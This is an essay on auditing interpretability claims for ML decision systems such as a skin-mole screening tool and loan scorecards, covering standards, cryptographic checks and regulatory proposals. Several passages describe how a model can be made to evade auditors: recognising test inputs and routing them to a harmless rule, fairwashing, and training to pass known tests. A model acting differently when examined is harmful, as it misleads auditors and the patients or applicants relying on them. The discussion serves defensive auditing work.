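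### Checking explanations from outside

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how much an outsider can learn by collecting decisions and their explanations. It treats an explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to hold for similar cases. A bank might tell an applicant, "for people like you, a late payment leads to refusal". To check that rule, an auditor has to find similar applicants and see whether the bank treated them as the rule predicts.

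An auditor checking an explanation about "applicants like you" may have no such applicants to compare. Suppose a model has 20 unrelated inputs, and "like you" means being in the same half of the population on each of them. Only about one applicant in a million would qualify, so an auditor with 10,000 applicants' records would have nobody to compare with for about 99 explanations in 100. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that auditors need more data as these groups get smaller, and say that in practice the groups are often too small to audit. They conclude that applicants can't verify such explanations by pooling their records, and that a third party needs deeper access to the model.

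The result doesn't apply to Shapley explanations, because they don't define a group of similar cases. It also doesn't count against a scorecard whose rule is supposed to hold for everyone, because every applicant's record is then a test of the rule. This is an advantage of a published formula over reasons given one case at a time. The mole tool has this advantage only if the vendor publishes how it combines the six scores.

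In *XAudit* (2022), explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries that auditors needed to check a model. But the paper leaves approximate and incorrect explanations to future research, and auditors can hardly use explanations as a shortcut when they are testing whether those explanations are true.

An examiner can test a model on invented applicants instead of waiting for similar real ones, but a dishonest vendor can exploit this. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack on LIME, which explains a decision by testing random variations of the input. These variations often look unlike real cases, so the attacker adds a component that recognises them and sends them to a harmless rule, while a biased model decides the real cases. LIME then reports the harmless rule as the explanation. The same attack would work against an examiner whose blurred photos are easy to recognise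 as tests.

In another attack, called fairwashing, the attacker starts with an unfair black box and looks for interpretable models that give nearly the same outputs but appear much fairer. A vendor could present the fairer model as a readable scorecard, keep running the black box, and call the product inherently interpretable. The rebuilding test would expose the disagreements between the two, but a few disagreements might be mistaken for rounding errors or delays in updating records. Proving that the product actually uses the scorecard requires access to the software that makes the decisions.

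These demonstrations show what a vendor could do, but not how often vendors do it. Because this is possible, an examiner can't treat a convincing explanation as a substitute for access, even if it held up under a round of queries.

### Testing a model without taking it away

Vendors can legitimately object to handing over weights because a leak could destroy the product's value. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give an examiner deep access while the model stays on the vendor's servers.

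The examiner could work remotely through software that runs tests on the model's internals and returns only the results. In one version, the examiner gets a mock model and mock data, uses them to write the tests, and submits the tests to run on the real ones. For the mole tool, the examiner could write a swapping test on the mock version and receive only the final accuracy. The software's designers have to be careful about what it returns, because sharing a few weights may be harmless, but some intermediate results would let the examiner reconstruct the model without seeing any weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

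Alternatively, the examiner could visit a secure room at the vendor's offices, which costs more but allows a wider range of tests. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They also suggest using confidentiality clauses, agreed terms for each engagement and rules against conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do. A company already trusts its own employees with the same secrets, even though rivals try to recruit them.

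Secrecy protects very simple models less than vendors suggest. If a scorecard returns each applicant's total points, anyone who can submit made-up applicants can work out the whole card by changing one input at a time. A vendor that allows unlimited queries but withholds the points for each input as a trade secret mainly slows the examiner down.

Cryptographic proofs can reduce how much the examiner has to see. The vendor publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint of the model that reveals nothing about its weights but would change if any of them did. With each recommendation, the vendor supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a calculation without seeing its secret inputs. The proof could show that the committed model produced the six scores from this photo and that a fixed formula turned those scores into the recommendation.

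That would be stronger evidence of faithfulness than any number of queries, and it could be combined with a visit. The examiner could inspect the model once in the secure room and record its fingerprint, and the clinic could then check every day that the vendor still uses the same model. But producing a proof takes far more computing than producing the recommendation. This hardly matters for a scorecard, but it can be a serious obstacle for a large neural network.

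A proof also covers only the steps included in its statement, which may leave out any cropping or recolouring the vendor's software does to the photo first. No proof of this kind can establish grounding. It shows that the number labelled "irregular border" entered the formula, but not that the number has anything to do with borders, so the examiner still needs the removal test.

### Do technical standards set a pass mark?

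A vendor may offer a standard instead of test results as evidence. The three documents it is most likely to cite are NIST's report, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, and a specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. None of them provides a pass mark for interpretability that an examiner could use.

NIST IR 8312, by Phillips and colleagues, sets out four principles. A system should give reasons, the intended recipients should understand them, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system works, and the system should detect when it is outside its limits. The second and third resemble usefulness and faithfulness. But the report says that its first principle "does not impose any metric of quality", and that researchers were still developing measures of whether explanations are accurate. It recommends that these measures be flexible, because a short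 explanation for a patient will leave out details that an engineer needs. A vendor can therefore claim to support these principles without meeting any numerical requirement.

IEEE 7001 sounds more demanding. IEEE (2022) describes it as setting "measurable, testable levels of transparency". Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who helped to write the draft standard, explain its levels in *IEEE P7001*. A system gets a level from 0 to 5 for each of five groups of people, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. The assessor decides whether the feature that defines a level is present or absent.

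In Winfield and colleagues' illustration for robots, a user manual is enough to reach level 1 for users. Level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 requires one that answers "what would you do if...?". The draft's definition of transparency requires the information to be honest, but it doesn't include a procedure, such as the removal test, for checking whether an answer is true. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that saying only that a system complies would be misleading. An examiner should ask for the level for each group and the evidence behind it.

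This is still useful for some purposes. An accident investigator needs a log of what the system did, and it is easy to check whether a log exists. Winfield and colleagues say that the right level depends on the harm a failure could cause, which makes more sense than requiring the same level for toys and medical devices. But the mole tool could reach the first level with a well-written manual, even if its six scores had no effect on its output.

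The newest document is ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification published in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Its introduction offers "practical guidance" and an explicitly non-exhaustive list of approaches. The contents include inherently interpretable components and a clause on evaluating explainability. The stated scope is to describe methods and explain where they apply, rather than to set a level that a product must reach. A vendor that cites the evaluation clause should say which measure it used and what result it got.

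Some of the definitions in a March 2025 draft from ISO/IEC would help in a contract. The draft defines an inherently interpretable model as one that holds its criteria and decision process "in an intelligible way in its structure or content", and notes that a model with millions of parameters doesn't usually qualify. It defines "behavioural accuracy" as how closely the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. The 17 per cent disagreement in the mole tool is a failure of behavioural accuracy. The draft's term "simulatability", the ability to work out the output mentally, corresponds to forward simulation in the reader test. An examiner can measure these properties, but the definitions don't set the level a model must reach.

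### Choosing a threshold

Without an existing standard, the examiner has to choose the pass marks, and should do so before seeing any results. Some claims already imply a pass mark. If the vendor says that the recommendation depends "only" on the scores, one verified exception disproves the claim. If it says "mainly", the parties have to agree on a numerical threshold.

Suppose the rebuilding test allows a gap of up to 3 points, and a new version of the mole tool has a gap of 2 points, plus or minus 1.7. The measured gap is below the limit, but the true gap could be as high as 3.7. The examiner should require the upper end of the range to be below 3, because otherwise a vendor could pass by insisting on a small, imprecise test. For the reader test, the lower end of the range should be above zero, or above the smallest benefit that would justify the extra cost.

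An average error of 5 per cent could mean that every explanation is slightly inaccurate, or that one in 20 is completely false. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg distinguish these cases by having the auditor set a limit on how inaccurate an explanation may be, then measure the share of cases that exceed it. A clinic with 2,000 patients might accept small inaccuracies in every explanation, but not false explanations for 100 patients.

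The examiner shouldn't combine the tests into a single score either. If the mole tool got full marks for readable form and half marks for everything else, it might have a respectable average and still mislead the doctors who relied on it. Only the parts that the vendor claims need limits. Each of those parts should have its own limit, which should be stricter where a false reason could hurt somebody.

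### Vendors who train to the test

When contracts depend on a test, vendors will try to pass it. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know what an auditor will test can change a system's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Even without any intent to defraud, an engineer whose manager wants a smaller gap in the rebuilding test will look for a training method that produces one.

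The easiest way to close the gap might make the mole tool worse. If the engineer trains the six scores to carry more information about the diagnosis, a probe will be able to reproduce the recommendation from them. But the "irregular border" score may then rise for any mole that looks like melanoma, whatever its border, which would make the tool more faithful but less grounded. An examiner who ran only the rebuilding test would record an improvement, while the removal test would probably show the damage.

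Vendors can game the removal test too, by training the model to lower a score whenever part of the photo is blurred. The control removals would catch this, since the score would fall just as much when the examiner blurred the background. The examiner can also vary the method, covering the border with normal skin in some photos and using natural pairs of photos in others. These tests are harder to game together than individually.

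The examiner can safely publish the procedures and limits in advance, and vendors need them to design honest products. The examiner should keep the photos and the particular alterations secret, and should replace them after each use because a vendor that fails will want to know which cases it got wrong. Some of the altered photos should look ordinary enough that software can't easily recognise them as a test.

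Casper and colleagues also warn that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it makes people trust a system without good reason and discourages further scrutiny. If the clinic's examiner had checked only the screen and the accuracy figure, the mole tool would have passed, and the nurses would probably have trusted its six scores more.

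## Should regulators require interpretability or proof that the system works?

The mole tool failed as an interpretable product, but it might still spot melanomas better than the nurses who use it. A regulator that required interpretability would keep it off the market, while one that considered only results might approve it with six misleading scores on the screen.

### Rudin's proposal

In a written statement to the US Senate, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin proposed banning black boxes from high-stakes decisions unless no interpretable model can do the task equally well. The ban would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. Rudin would allow exceptions where the model is always right or where people can easily check its answer.

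The proposal concerns models that predict uncertain outcomes from tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. Rudin says that models small enough to fit on an index card do as well as deep learning on such problems. One example is 2HELPS2B, a score from Rudin's own lab that adds up points for features neurologists read from a critically ill patient's brain activity, then converts the total into a risk of seizure.

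The other example is a 2018 competition sponsored by the credit-scoring company FICO and others. The organisers gave entrants loan data and told them to build a black box and explain it, because they didn't think an accurate interpretable model was possible. According to Rudin, newer algorithms have produced models for the same data that fit on an index card and are as accurate as deep learning.

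### Why a simple model can be as accurate

The theory behind the proposal starts with the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that if there are many good models, some are likely to be interpretable.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why so many models can perform nearly as well as the best one. Noise here means the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. Suppose 20 of 100 borrowers with nearly identical records default. A very flexible model will find patterns in who happened to default, but those patterns won't recur among new borrowers. When the model does badly on new data, the analyst switches to a simpler type of model. Among models of that type, a larger share come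 close to the best one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that noise would force the analyst to simplify even if a complex process had produced the data.

The last step depends on how well simple models can approximate complex ones. If they can approximate them closely, and the set of good models is large enough, the set will include a simple one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which this holds. Not every dataset will meet those conditions, so the theory is a good reason to look for a simple model but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

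*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) supports Rudin. In this study of heart disease screening, an Explainable Boosting Machine scored 0.843 and the best black box scored 0.844. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat a difference of less than 0.005 as negligible. The Explainable Boosting Machine also took 0.1 seconds to assess 88,413 people, while the best black box took 19 minutes.

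Simple models do much worse on some other datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, the method behind many scorecards, nearly matched boosted trees on one dataset (0.701 against 0.716) but scored far lower on another (0.224 against 0.638). The paper's own model, which it classes as fully interpretable, scored 0.634 on the second dataset. But that model is a neural network, and a reader has to rely on descriptions of its internal features to understand it. An examiner would have to test those descriptions as carefully as the labels in a concept bottleneck model.

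Black boxes are also still improving. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a new model, TabPFN-3, beat a leading boosted-tree method on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. Both are black boxes, so the result doesn't show whether a readable model could have done as well.

The theory is weaker for images and text, where complex neural networks dominate. Rudin points out that a photo of a chair always shows a chair, so the data has little noise and there may be fewer equally good models. Many medical images are as complex as any photo but may not settle the diagnosis, since two moles can look the same when only one is malignant.

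Rudin also told the Senate that interpretable neural networks can perform as well as black boxes on images, and gave ProtoPNet's classification of a clay-coloured sparrow as an example of reasoning that people can follow. But Hoffmann and colleagues made ProtoPNet match a bird's head to a stomach by adding invisible noise. A ban on black boxes that accepted ProtoPNet as interpretable would still allow a model whose reasoning people can't follow.

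### Who proves that no readable model is good enough?

Rudin's exception would be hard to enforce. A vendor can show that its own interpretable models did worse, but not that nobody could build a better one. A vendor that wants to sell a black box also has little reason to try hard to build one.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, tended to do best at predicting numbers. The ranking was harder to predict for tasks that sort cases into classes, such as borrowers who will or won't default. A vendor that tried one interpretable method on loan data and gave up has therefore shown very little about whether another would work.

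A regulator could make the rule workable by requiring vendors to try several listed methods and publish the results. It would also have to define "equally accurate" in advance, as the heart disease researchers did. Complying would take vendors extra time, since models designed to have few terms took significantly longer to train in the comparison of sixteen methods. The rule would also give vendors a much stronger incentive to call their models "interpretable", so regulators would need to test that claim.

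### The medical case for testing

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a blanket preference for simpler models in medicine is "a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote London's point that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. A plausible explanation can even do harm. Surgeons used to perform radical mastectomies because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials later showed they were wrong.

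London's argument counts against an interpretable model only if it is less accurate than the black box. Suppose a black box finds 90 of every 100 melanomas and an interpretable model finds 87. Choosing the interpretable model delays three patients' diagnoses, unless its display helps doctors catch at least three more of the melanomas the model misses than they would with the black box. If the two models are equally accurate, as Rudin says they usually are on tabular data, choosing the interpretable one delays no extra diagnoses.

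In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) object instead to requiring post-hoc explanations for black boxes. They say such explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. Changing a few pixels can also change the explanation, and a regulator that allowed only models with good explanations might exclude the most accurate ones. They would prefer more clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices.

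They say interpretable models aren't the main target of their criticism, but they warn that requiring such models would mean giving up deep learning. They would use a black box to detect irregular heartbeats if it was more accurate. But they would use an interpretable model to decide which patients get scarce dialysis machines, even if it was less accurate, because a fair procedure needs clear reasons fixed in advance. A vendor therefore can't cite them to argue for preferring a black box in every medical decision.

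Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) also criticise post-hoc explanations and want thorough validation instead. According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour but doubts that they help with a particular patient, because a doctor often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense. Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mostly a problem with images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised a kidney or something else in that area. But a doctor can judge whether a high glucose reading is a sensible reason for a high risk score.

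*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns that doctors may dismiss a good model because the reasons for its predictions conflict with what they know about causes. This could happen with a readable model too, since a factor can predict an outcome without causing it.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the whole debate and finds that the case against black boxes is compelling when they act autonomously, but not compelling for all medical AI that lacks explanations.

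### What a trial can miss

Cinà and colleagues argue that regulators can require both testing and explanation rather than choosing between them. They point out that trials are slow and expensive, quickly go out of date, and often enrol patients who differ from those in ordinary practice. If developers can see how a model works, they may be able to discard a bad one before testing it on anybody.

A trial in one hospital is also weak evidence of how a model will perform in another with different scanners. Testing accuracy again at the second hospital would help, but *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* points out that a model could stay accurate there while relying on different features. The hospital might then be surprised when those features change. An interpretable model gives better warning only if its parts are grounded. ProtoPNet's display did not reveal that the network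 had learned to recognise compressed photos, so the risk of hidden shortcuts is a reason to want displays that have been tested.

Accuracy tests also miss some dangerous patterns because those patterns hold in the data, as the pneumonia model's asthma pattern did. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit might have exposed the danger, but only by putting patients at risk.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate interpretable model could benefit patients more, because doctors may reject advice they don't understand. That is plausible, but people who could see a model's formula for apartment prices were worse at correcting its mistake. Testing how doctors perform with each model would show which one helps patients more, and Babic and colleagues also want regulators to look at that performance.

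The case for testing is weakest when someone needs to contest a decision. If a lender refuses an applicant over a late payment that never happened, it doesn't help the applicant to learn that the model is right 95 per cent of the time. Lenders also usually can't find out whether the people they refused would have repaid, whereas a biopsy can show whether a mole was malignant. Knowing the model's true reasons therefore matters more in lending than in diagnosis, because it may be the only way to discover a wrongful refusal.

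### The open-box fallacy

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that looking inside a model can provide useful evidence about whether to deploy it, but shouldn't be the deciding test. Hospitals and licensing bodies decide whether surgeons may operate using exams, supervised practice, results and the power to withdraw permission, without requiring a theory of the surgeon's brain. Konrad and colleagues also cite a clinical study in which a model's internal numbers revealed hazards better than its output reflected them, by 53 points. The model's answers could therefore be wrong even when the right information was visible inside it.

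They would approve a particular use of a model, not the model in general, and only if it meets six conditions:

- people use it for the approved purpose;
- someone can check its outputs;
- someone monitors it after release;
- a named party is responsible for it;
- the people it affects can get reasons and appeal;
- there are triggers, set in advance, for restricting or withdrawing it.

Each condition scores 1 or 0, and the overall result is the lowest score. If the mole tool met every condition except monitoring, its average would be 0.83, but its result would be 0 and the clinic couldn't use it. This is stricter than current practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a finding that the documents for only 62 of 692 FDA-authorised AI devices included a prospective study for monitoring after sale.

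In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) also put more weight on testing. They would accept a reliable black box if there are other safeguards, such as liability for harm and human oversight in sensitive uses. They would consider a readable model unsuitable for high-stakes decisions if nobody had properly validated it, but would let its developer test it in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting with lighter rules.

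The two proposals differ in what good test results can make up for. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel let good results make up for a lack of explanation, but still want developers to invest in explanations at reasonable cost when the benefit is significant. Konrad and colleagues don't require developers to explain how a model works, but they don't let good results make up for a missing right of appeal. Suppose a bank screens applicants with an accurate black-box model and gives those it rejects no way to appeal. Konrad and colleagues would forbid the bank from using the model, while Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel might allow it with other safeguards.

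Neither proposal includes a test of whether the reasons are true. Konrad and colleagues treat a documented appeals process, with measured response times and outcomes, as the evidence that people can contest decisions. A bank could have such a process and still give applicants false reasons. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel warn that explanations can mislead, but they classify systems only as explainable or opaque. The mole tool, with its six named scores, could easily pass as explainable.

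### What to do with an unproven claim

When a vendor hasn't proved that its model is interpretable, a regulator can ignore the claim, credit only the parts that someone has tested, or refuse the product. The best choice depends on what the vendor wants to use the claim for.

| Use of the claim | Response if it is unproven | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid review, as with FDA's exemption | Refuse the exemption and review the product normally | The vendor pays for a review, and patients may wait longer |
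| To meet a legal duty to give reasons | Bar the product from those decisions until someone has tested its reasons for faithfulness | The lender needs another model in the meantime |
| To sell the product | Ignore the claim when judging performance, but make the vendor prove it or drop it | The vendor may lose sales |

Exempting a model from other checks because its vendor says it is interpretable is risky. If the claim is false, nobody may have checked either the model's reasons or its accuracy. If the regulator refuses the exemption, a good black-box model can still reach patients through ordinary review.

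In the second case, the lender could also keep the model and take its reasons from a post-hoc method that has passed a faithfulness test, because the law requires true reasons but doesn't require an interpretable model.

In the third case, ignoring the claim isn't enough if the six scores stay on the screen, because the clinic's nurses will still read them. The regulator could have the vendor remove the scores or mark them as untested. Patients might lose little if the scores were removed, since the clinic's test didn't show that they helped nurses catch errors.

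Crediting only the tested parts works for all three uses. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a journal editorial, similarly treats accuracy, faithfulness, user comprehension and patient benefit as different properties, and says that proving one shouldn't replace testing the others. Buyers may still read "tested for faithfulness" as "interpretable", so a certificate should also list what nobody has tested.

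This approach also lets small vendors limit their costs. For the mole tool, the rebuilding test needs a few thousand photos and a computer. A reader test large enough to detect a 4-point benefit needs about 4,700 judgments, or 78 hours of nurses' time at one minute per judgment. A small company could run only the rebuilding test and make no claim that its display helps nurses.

Refusing every product with an unproven claim would have greater drawbacks. Large companies could afford the tests more easily, so buyers might have fewer vendors to choose from. Patients would also be worse off if a rejected product was better than their current care. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel want public money for shared test data and computing, particularly to help smaller firms. Rudin suggests that NIST, which already tests facial recognition algorithms from any company that submits them, could test other kinds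 of algorithms too. Shared data would have to include labels for features such as irregular borders, because otherwise vendors could use the data to prove accuracy but not grounding.

Leniency also harms people who may never find out. An applicant who gets a false reason for a refusal could spend months paying down a credit card that had nothing to do with the decision. A small vendor that can't afford to test whether a complex model's stated reasons are accurate could sell lenders a scorecard instead, since an examiner can check a scorecard's reasons in an afternoon.
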